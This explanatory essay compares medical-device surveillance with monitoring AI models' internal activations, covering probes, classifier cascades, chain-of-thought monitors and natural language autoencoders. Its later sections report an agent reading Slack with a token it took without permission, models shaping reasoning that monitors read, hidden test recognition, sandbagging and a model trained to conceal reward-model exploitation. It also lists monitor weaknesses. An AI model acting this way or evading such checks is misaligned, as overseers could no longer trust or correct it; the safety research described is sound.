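# Monitoring the internals of deployed AI models on the pattern of medical device surveillance

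## Device surveillance and the proposal to apply it to model internals

Post-market surveillance is the systematic collection and study of data on a product's safety after it goes on sale. Medical device makers are required by law to do it in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere. The part that deals with reporting incidents and acting on them is called vigilance. Developers of large AI models can now read some of the numbers a model computes internally while it serves users, and flag exchanges that look dangerous. The proposal is to treat those flags roughly as a device maker should treat complaints, by looking for patterns in them, reporting the serious ones to a regulator, and repairing or withdrawing the model if a pattern proves real.

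Device surveillance mostly counts harms and failures that have already happened, whereas a reading of a model's internals detects a state that may precede a harm or be unrelated to one.

### One fault, from first complaint to recall

Philips Respironics made ventilators and the bedside machines that push air through a mask for people with sleep apnoea. The foam that reduced noise inside the machines could break down, and users could then inhale or swallow black pieces of it and invisible chemicals.

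Warnings of "black particles" or "dirt and dust" in the machines' airway chambers began as early as 2010, according to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that Brusco (2023) summarised. ProPublica alleges that Philips withheld most of these warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. A complaint that reaches the FDA becomes a **report**, the first step of surveillance. A maker has to file a report when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that the device malfunctioned (failed to perform as specified or intended, with or without harm) in a way that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024) counts 30 reports about the foam from Philips between 2011 and April 2021, none of which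 mentioned an injury or a death.

Thirty reports in ten years, on a product with millions of users, hardly amount to a **signal**, which is evidence from many reports that a product may have a new or growing problem. But the company's own files contained at least 110 complaints from 2014 to 2017 directly about the foam breaking down, according to NBC Chicago's review of the results of a later FDA inspection.

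A signal should lead to an **investigation**, but in this case the process stalled at that step. The FDA (2021) inspector noted that another Philips entity had introduced preventive maintenance after foam complaints received in or before 2015. Philips Respironics itself had documented no further investigation, risk analysis or design review. *FDA inspection turns up more problems for Philips Respironics*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, also lists 14 tests, assessments or incidents from 2016 onwards that led to no corrective action. Senior management knew of the problem by January 2020.

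**Corrective action**, the last step, came in 2021. Philips told the FDA in April that it meant to act and announced the recall in June. According to the FDA (2024), the recall covered 15 million devices worldwide. The term "recall" covers both correction, which fixes a product where it is in use, and removal, which takes it out of use. Both were slow in this case. In March 2022 the FDA ordered Philips to notify users properly because the company's own efforts had been inadequate, and in April 2024 a federal court entered a decree requiring Philips to follow a plan for repairs, replacements and partial refunds.

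After April 2021, more than 116,000 reports came in by the end of September 2023, including 561 that reported a death. The rise from 30 reports before the recall does not measure how much worse the foam got, because publicity prompts people to report and the earlier figure partly reflects what Philips chose to file. The reported injuries include cancer, pneumonia and headache, which people also get without using a machine. The FDA warns that such reports usually cannot establish how common a problem is or what caused it. The term "adverse event" covers any harm that occurs during the use of a product, whether or not the product is shown to have caused it. The foam's health risks are still partly unresolved. When the FDA asked Philips for more foam tests, it kept its advice about potential health risks in place. Philips' *Respironics FAQ* (2026) describes those tests as complete and as confirming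 the company's earlier findings, with work on the ventilators still going on.

One dispute from the inspection has a close parallel in AI monitoring. The FDA counted over 222,000 complaints since 2008 that contained keywords such as "particles", "debris", "airway" and "black". Citeline's *'A Very Broad Search'* (2021) reports that the chief executive of Philips objected that this was a wild overcount. He had a point, since "airway" will appear in all sorts of complaints about a breathing machine. But the count also included the 110 complaints that were plainly about the foam, and a company that dismisses all the results because most are irrelevant will miss them.

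Sometimes the signal comes from outside the company. In 2005 a young man died after his implanted defibrillator, made by the Guidant Corporation, short-circuited. HealthDay reported that after his death his doctors searched the FDA's database of adverse events, which outsiders could search, and found similar failures. The same device was implanted in 47 of their other patients. Guidant recalled about 29,000 devices that June. *Citing Flaws Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reported that, for one model, Guidant had not told doctors about the flaw for more than three years.

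### Why testing before sale is not enough

The largest trials of a new drug usually involve up to 3,000 volunteers, and device trials can be smaller. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 people includes no such case is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74 percent. If 15 million people then use the product, it will seriously harm about 1,500 of them. Enrolling more people would make the trial more likely to include a case, but running it better would make little difference.

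People also use devices differently in the field than in a trial. For example, the FDA ordered Philips to keep a prominent warning about ozone cleaners on its recall page. The hazard from these cleaners depends on what owners do with their machines at home.

Both reasons apply to AI models, the second more strongly. A breathing machine has one purpose, while people use a general-purpose model to write software, discuss their illnesses and run errands on the internet, and other companies retrain it or build it into their own products. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), argues that the most serious risks of advanced systems often emerge only after release, and that models keep surprising even their developers. This supports monitoring models in use but leaves open what to monitor.

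### Activations, probes and two error rates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, typically several thousand in a large model, and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous ones. These numbers are called activations, and they are what "internals" means here. Training shapes these numbers and nobody assigns them a meaning, so a person looking at a raw list would learn nothing from it.

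A probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into a score for one property, say, whether the user is asking for help with a biological weapon. To build one, developers collect exchanges that people have labelled as dangerous or harmless, run them through the model, and save the activations at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight to each number so that the two groups come apart as cleanly as possible. In the simplest case the score is

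s = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w the list of fitted weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. In service, the system computes this score as the model works, combines the scores of the separate tokens (by taking their average, for instance, or the highest), and compares the result with a threshold. An exchange whose score exceeds the threshold is an alarm. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work.

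The fitted weights capture whatever separated the two groups of examples, which may not be danger. If all the dangerous examples were about chemistry and all the harmless ones about cooking, the probe would detect chemistry. The only way to check for this problem is to test the probe on exchanges unlike those used to build it.

Two numbers describe how well a probe does. Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Take 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous, and a probe with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent:

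- Of the 100 dangerous exchanges, the probe flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 99,900 harmless exchanges, it flags 999.

That makes 1,089 alarms, of which only 90 are true, for a positive predictive value of about 8 percent. The value is low even though both error rates seem low, because harmless exchanges outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one. If dangerous exchanges were ten times rarer, the same probe would produce 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The FDA's 222,000 keyword hits had the same problem.

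### Who proposed device oversight for AI

The comparison between AI and the products that the FDA regulates predates today's chatbots. Andrew Tutt argued in "An FDA for Algorithms" that complex drugs resemble black-box algorithms, and that the agency's history of crises was worth studying before AI had its own. For years the discussion was mostly about whether a government agency should have to license a model before anyone can use it. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued that this would lead to stagnation. Their objection has much less force against surveillance, which monitors a product after it enters the market.

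*Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposed applying nearly all of the FDA's system for medical devices to foundation models (general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which others build products). Drawing on the literature and interviews with 20 experts, it concluded that these models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of devices, and more novel. It recommended requiring approval before release, and afterwards an easy way for users to complain and disclosure of incidents, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Developers and hosts would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful. The report also argued that AI developers have an advantage over device makers, because a developer that serves a model from its own computers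 keeps control of it and can usually correct a fault there. Philips, by contrast, had to reach devices in millions of homes.

A year later, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the American AI Now Institute, was more sceptical. The institute took no position on whether AI needs its own agency. Its main lesson from the FDA was that companies learned how their drugs worked because a regulator made them produce the evidence. It argued that the FDA's power peaks just before approval, when a company needs the agency's permission to sell, and drops sharply once the product is on the market. The Philips case fits that view well, since almost three years passed between the recall and the court decree. The institute also doubted that the FDA's approach suits foundation models, because nobody can list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might do, and thought it worked better for particular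 applications.

That doubt applies to probes, because a probe measures activity inside the foundation model itself, the layer where AI Now expects the most trouble, and because someone must choose which hazard it should detect before anyone can build it.

The proposal closest to device surveillance in the narrow sense came from Stanford. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) compared 11 existing reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aviation, vehicles, cybersecurity and AI, then designed their own, leaving approval aside. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events, at least at first, and voluntary reports for the rest, with some legal protection for those who report honestly. A broad duty, they argue, would overwhelm the agency with low-grade reports. They value such systems because the FDA can use them to watch for risks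 it has not specified in advance. They concede that reports give little indication of the size of a risk unless someone knows how often people use the model and for what, and that a reporter has to recognise an event before reporting it.

All three proposals borrow mainly the reporting of outcomes. Gailmard and colleagues define their system as passive, meaning that it collects what others send in, and "a realized event" triggers each report. Their design does not use readings of activations. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests screening user prompts as one source of feedback, but this examines what people type rather than the state of the model as it answers. A more recent survey, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier comparisons between AI practice and healthcare standards but sets monitoring and reporting aside to keep its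 scope manageable. None of these works combines device-style reporting with the monitoring of internals, though other work in this fast-growing literature may have done so.

### How an alarm differs from a report

Joined together, the two would line up roughly as follows.

| Step | Medical device | AI model with monitored internals |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A maker, clinician or patient describes a harm or malfunction | A probe score exceeds the threshold and raises an alarm |
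| Signal | Similar reports accumulate beyond what one would expect | Alarms of one kind rise or cluster |
| Investigation | Engineers examine devices, complaints and test results | Staff read the flagged exchanges and try to reproduce the behaviour |
| Corrective action | The maker repairs, replaces or withdraws the device | The developer adds a safeguard, retrains the model or withdraws it |

The first row is the weakest match. Suppose a probe for chemical weapons raises four alarms. In the first exchange, a student asked a harmless question about how nerve agents affect the body. In the second, the request was dangerous and the model refused it. In the third, the model gave real help but the user did nothing with it. In the fourth, the user acted on the model's help months later, and nobody traced the attack to the conversation. Only the fourth involves a harm, but the alarm looks the same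 in every case. Even "malfunction" fits only the last two, since a model that refuses a dangerous request has done what its makers intended. By contrast, black particles in an air tube are evidence that part of the machine has disintegrated.

Alarms have one clear advantage over device reports. The FDA cannot work out from its reports how common a fault is, because many events go unreported and it lacks details such as how often people use the device. A developer that screens all its traffic knows exactly how many exchanges it screened and how many raised an alarm, so it can calculate an alarm rate every hour and compare one week, or one version of a model, with the next. But it does not know which of those exchanges led to harm.

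Alarms also cannot replace complaints, because an alarm detects only the problems that someone thought to look for. A patient who finds black dust in a mask can report it even if no engineer anticipated a problem with the foam. A probe for chemical weapons will not detect that a model is encouraging a lonely user to stop taking medication.

Internals monitoring more closely resembles what regulators call active surveillance, in which the agency searches existing data for problems instead of waiting for complaints. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative, for example, uses electronic health databases to monitor the safety of approved products. Unlike those databases, which record what happened to patients, a log of probe scores contains no information about outcomes.

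## Watching for known hazards with probes

Developers already run probes on live traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that helped Google put probes into the public versions of its Gemini models, where they detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a month in which Anthropic ran a probe on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's system for monitoring internal traffic. Above them are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and human staff.

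How well a probe works depends a good deal on one dull-looking choice, which is how to turn thousands of scores into one.

### From one token to a million

With x, w and b as before, the raw score of a linear probe at token t is

z_t = w · x_t + b

The function σ never changes which of two scores is higher, so it can wait until the end. Common rules for combining the raw scores of an exchange's n tokens into a single score S are:

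- The mean, S = (z_1 + … + z_n) / n.
- An exponential moving average, m_t = α z_t + (1 − α) m_{t−1}, which updates a running score with each new token. S is the highest value the running score reaches.
- The maximum over windows. The probe averages the scores in every run of M consecutive tokens, and S is the highest of these averages.

Suppose a dangerous request has 200 tokens that score +3 each, and the harmless tokens around it score −3 each. With 100 harmless tokens, the mean is +1, so a threshold of 0 catches the request. With 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the mean is −2.999, almost the same as for the code alone, so the threshold misses the request. A 16-token window inside the request averages +3 in both cases.

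Windows have the opposite weakness, because longer inputs create more chances for a false alarm. A harmless input of 900,000 tokens contains nearly 900,000 windows. If one harmless window in ten million crosses the threshold, up to 9 percent of harmless inputs that long will raise an alarm, compared with at most 0.003 percent of those with 300 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues measured these effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cyberattacks are a hard subject for a monitor, because people who defend computer systems ask much the same questions as people who attack them. The researchers trained their probes on 3,175 examples. They deliberately kept long inputs out of the training set, since including them made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on material that differed from the training set: ordinary coding requests, harmless questions about security, conversations that turn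 malicious after several turns, known jailbreaks (prompts that people have devised to get past a model's safeguards), and very long inputs. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Some of the error rates, in percent, were:

| Monitor | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
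|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 |
| Attention probe with windows | 1.2 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

As expected from the arithmetic, the mean missed 14 percent of short attacks and 99 percent of long ones. The moving average caught nearly all the long attacks. But the researchers set α to 0.5, which puts 94 percent of the weight on the latest four tokens, so it behaves like a very short window. It also flagged 14 percent of the harmless long inputs and 75 percent of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

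An attention probe takes a weighted average across tokens and learns which ones should count most. This worked well on known jailbreaks, but in very long inputs the harmless tokens still outweighed the dangerous ones. For further experiments, the researchers selected a probe that takes the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the harmless long inputs, although its training set contained no long inputs.

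That is a large improvement on the mean, but the selected probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and 42 percent of a set that the researchers had generated automatically to get past monitors. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 percent of that set. The moving average did worse than the plain mean on the researchers' overall measure, because that measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A developer more worried about missed attacks might rank the two the other way round.

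Google's researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes inputs that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to Flash. Kramár and colleagues put the share sent to Flash at 8 percent in their main comparison and about 3 percent in an appendix. Either way, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, and one version beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

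### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic adopted probes to reduce the compute its classifiers needed. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs, and according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they increased compute use by 23.7 percent. Because they read inputs and outputs separately, they missed some harmful exchanges that only make sense as a whole. An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, resisted attacks better but used 50 percent more compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a linear probe in front of it to screen every exchange and pass on only those that looked suspicious.

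Their probe reads every layer of the model, while Google's reads only one. It joins the layers' activations into one list, so a model with L layers of d numbers each gives L × d numbers per token. On about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break the safeguards, the all-layer probe missed roughly 1.4 percent of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. Kramár and colleagues say their own study is limited because they did not compare their probes with all-layer ones.

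During training, the probe averages its raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. The probe misses more attacks when the window is much shorter or much longer. In deployment, the system uses an exponential moving average instead, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

Training also has to deal with a mismatch. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token, before the rest of the answer exists. If a harmful exchange opens with three harmless paragraphs, an ordinary training procedure would push the probe to treat those paragraphs as harmful too. The researchers' remedy is to weight the penalty at each token:

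loss = Σ_t v_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), with v_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u / τ)

Here z̄_t is the smoothed score at token t, y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and ℓ is the standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights v_t concentrate on high scores. If the opening of a harmful exchange scores −4 and a later passage scores +2, each token in the later passage weighs e^6, or about 400, times as much as one in the opening, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring tokens. This penalises false alarms heavily, which is appropriate because a single alarm can cut off an answer in deployment. The weighting and the smoothing each reduced successful attacks, and combining them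 reduced attacks most.

When the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic built from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, and combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The final decision still uses the probe's score after a more capable classifier has read the same exchange, because the two tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers did, so each can correct some of the other's errors.

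Anthropic tested the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, running it on real traffic alongside the system in use. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. The computing overhead was about one-fortieth of that of the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

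The probe greatly reduced the compute needed for monitoring, but it is less clear that it reduced refusals. The refusal rate with the probe was 0.05 percent, compared with the 0.38 percent published for the original system. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original design, it refused only 0.073 percent of production traffic, and the exchange classifier refused 0.038 percent, slightly less than with the probe.

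Anthropic also offered bounties for breaking the system. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was the lowest of the four systems in the study, but it is based on a single success. Attackers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in the oldest system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The new system is probably more robust than the oldest, but the count alone does not establish this.

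### What it costs to read every token

For each number in its input, a linear probe does one multiplication and one addition. Cunningham and colleagues work through an all-layer probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which by their figures has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. A small one with 4 billion parameters therefore performs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. If the monitored model had twice as many layers, each twice as wide, the separate model would still perform about 5,000 times as many operations as the probe.

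The probe also detects a fair amount for how little computation it needs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier research at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model. For a model with 200 billion parameters, that classifier would have 4 billion.

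In a cascade, the second stage uses nearly all the computation. If 5.5 percent of traffic goes to a model that uses 8 billion operations per token, the second stage averages 440 million operations per token across all traffic, over a thousand times what the probe uses. Halving the share of traffic that the probe escalates would therefore nearly halve the total computation, while making the probe more efficient would hardly reduce it.

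Counting operations understates the burden of adding a probe to a working service. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured that burden at Reflection AI, an American developer, by holding back each token until its probe score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four processors, output fell by 4.8 percent and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor just for the probe cut the loss in output to 0.6 percent but required 25 percent more hardware.

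A service that only logs scores can avoid the delay. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes free software that runs probes either inline, where they can stop an answer before the next token, or asynchronously, where they score it without delaying it. The asynchronous mode would be enough for surveillance in the medical-device sense, since counting alarms does not require stopping answers. Such software also lets a company that hosts someone else's downloadable model monitor it without building the tools. Alfano and colleagues released their software for two widely used serving programs, and they cite production monitors that the interpretability company Goodfire built for one downloadable model, Kimi K3.

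### High stakes and long sessions

Probes can also have a broader target than misuse. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used them to look for exchanges in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments, even though the user may be honest. This target is closer to a device regulator's concerns because it covers exchanges where a malfunction could hurt someone.

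The researchers trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by another model, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random dangerous case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes performed as well as medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the compute.

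But a monitor can rank cases well and still miss most of the dangerous ones at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55 percent. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither was good enough to act on its own where false alarms would affect users, and proposed using the probe as a first filter. Their filter passes on the cases with scores nearest the median, where they assume the probe is least certain. This works on their test data, half of which is high-stakes by design. In traffic where dangerous exchanges are rare, the median exchange is plainly harmless, so Anthropic's rule of passing on the highest-scoring exchanges makes more sense.

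When an agent works for hours, monitoring also has to locate the harm within the session. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that carries a summary of earlier tokens forward as it reads, and trained it on over a million labelled "chunks", each a single request, action or explanation. At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5 percent of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, while the much larger Kimi K3 caught 72.7 percent by reading the text. When the limit was 1 percent, the probe caught 65.0 percent and Kimi K3 caught 27.7 percent.

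Much of the difference came from the labels. The researchers trained otherwise identical probes with one label per session. On a scale like AUROC's, these probes scored slightly higher at detecting whether a session contained harm (0.958 against 0.947) but far lower at finding the harmful requests within it (0.641 against 0.900). Anthropic trained its probe on labels for whole exchanges, and Google trained its probe on labels for whole inputs.

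When alarms are used as reports, separate scores for the request and the answer could distinguish a malfunction from a safeguard that worked, which a single alarm for the whole exchange cannot do. The separation is still rough. In sessions that contained harm, the probe flagged 21 percent of the chunks labelled harmless, compared with 0.8 percent in sessions without harm. When the researchers read some of these apparent false alarms, many looked harmful, so part of the error lies in the labels. Of the 2,828 sessions with harm, the first alarm came during or before the first harmful chunk in 1,865 and later in 795, and there was no alarm in the other 168.

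### What labelled examples leave out

McKenzie and colleagues point out that collecting examples for each hazard takes a lot of work, and any hazard that developers overlook remains a blind spot. Even when developers target a specific hazard, the probe may learn to detect something slightly different. The high-stakes probe flagged a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". They had already removed training examples that leaned too heavily on telltale words, so filtering the data does not fully solve the problem. A good test score does not rule it out either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that even a monitor that scores 0.998 on this kind of test need not be identifying malicious content.

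Error rates also change with the traffic. With its thresholds fixed, Reflection AI's probe flagged 5.4 percent of harmless sessions in the main test but 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. It caught 79 percent of single requests about cyberattacks. Data from deployment was harder to classify than the synthetic sessions the company had generated for training. If the alarm rate doubles in a week, misuse may therefore have doubled, or the probe may be seeing traffic from a new group of customers.

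Developers can repair some of this with little extra data. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the monitor would run noticeably improved the high-stakes probe, and with enough examples it outperformed the best language model that the researchers had prompted to do the same job. But those examples are hard to find when the hazard is rare, and the repair may not last. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* lists staleness after a model update as a separate problem. After an update, the developer would have to test the probe again, and perhaps retrain it, before comparing alarm rates across versions.

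The sources differ on how hard it is to evade a probe deliberately. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. McKenzie and colleagues warn that linear probes are known to be vulnerable to targeted attacks, though these often require access to the model's weights. Both positions can hold for a model like Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not release. Probes offer much less assurance against evasion in models that anyone can download.

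Most probes in use are meant to detect misuse by users. Work on detecting faults in the model itself is more recent. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it. OpenAI's internal system monitors agents for unauthorised actions.

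## Looking for hidden reasoning and deception

Probes for cyberattacks and weapons mostly catch people misusing a model that works as designed. A model that deletes files without permission, cheats on a task or misleads the person it works for is more like Philips' crumbling foam, because the fault is in the model itself. Such a fault may not be detectable from the user's request, and sometimes it isn't detectable from the model's answer either.

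Most monitoring for these faults relies on reading text. Modern models usually write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer or act, and a second model can read this along with the commands the first one runs. OpenAI built a monitor of this kind for its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a similar monitor now covers all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. The internal monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, with level 3 for actions a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

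OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 past internal coding tasks. Each model wrote a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated the tools' responses. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent) at level 3, and none at level 4. In one flagged case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. In medical device terms, this is a malfunction with no known harm, and it was plainly visible in the model's commands.

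### What written reasoning leaves out

OpenAI expects that a monitor given only a model's actions will catch many highly destructive ones. Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a model that fails a safety test on purpose can produce the same output as one that lacks the ability. The model's written reasoning matters most in such cases, but it has become less informative.

OpenAI measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning by asking the monitor about what the model did, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer, and checking the monitor's verdict against known facts. It found "a substantial decrease" for Astra compared with earlier models, mainly because Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Most of the gap closes when Astra reasons at length, except in a few tests. In one of these, built on health questions, the planted material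 shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that material.

Models can also influence what a monitor reads. When OpenAI told Astra to control a feature of its reasoning, it complied in 60.9 percent of texts of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol.

Astra is harder to check than Sol, although OpenAI's other tests found that it respects security restrictions more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Activation monitoring is one alternative under study, according to the system card.

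### Turning activations into words

A probe answers one question that someone chose in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes an open description of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it at Anthropic from copies of the model they wanted to study:

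1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers save its activation h at one token and one layer.
2. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, sees only this description and produces its own estimate, ĥ, of the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

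If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has too little to work from and the error rises. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a lower error. The researchers express the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many texts. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

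An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code, so the error can be low even if the description is false or unreadable. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words.

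The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the descriptions mention. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. In roughly half the attempts, the model's line then ended in "mouse" or "house".

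The method has already helped trace a defect in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to that language long before the model switched to it, as if it were the user's native language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. Device makers' engineers work in a similar way when they trace a failure to a bad batch of material.

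### Unspoken recognition of a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, it may not behave as well in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had another model check whether each description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the checking model on 97 percent of them.

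The main results come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Its method flagged signs that the model suspected a test in 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data. It also flagged such signs in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in any of them.

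The researchers had no ground truth for what the model believed, so they checked whether the measure changed as expected. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

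These checks are better for comparing conditions than for estimating absolute percentages. If signs of recognition occurred independently from token to token, flagging 26 percent of problems after reading 50 tokens from each would mean that about 0.6 percent of descriptions contained such signs. Reading only ten tokens per problem would have flagged about 6 percent. The check also counted descriptions that mentioned SWE-bench's format, so some of the 26 percent may reflect familiarity with a well-known set of problems rather than suspicion.

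The method produced clear false positives and false negatives. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found recognition of the test less often than the model openly wrote about it. The 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens showed no sign of recognition.

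### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a model's hidden motive. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

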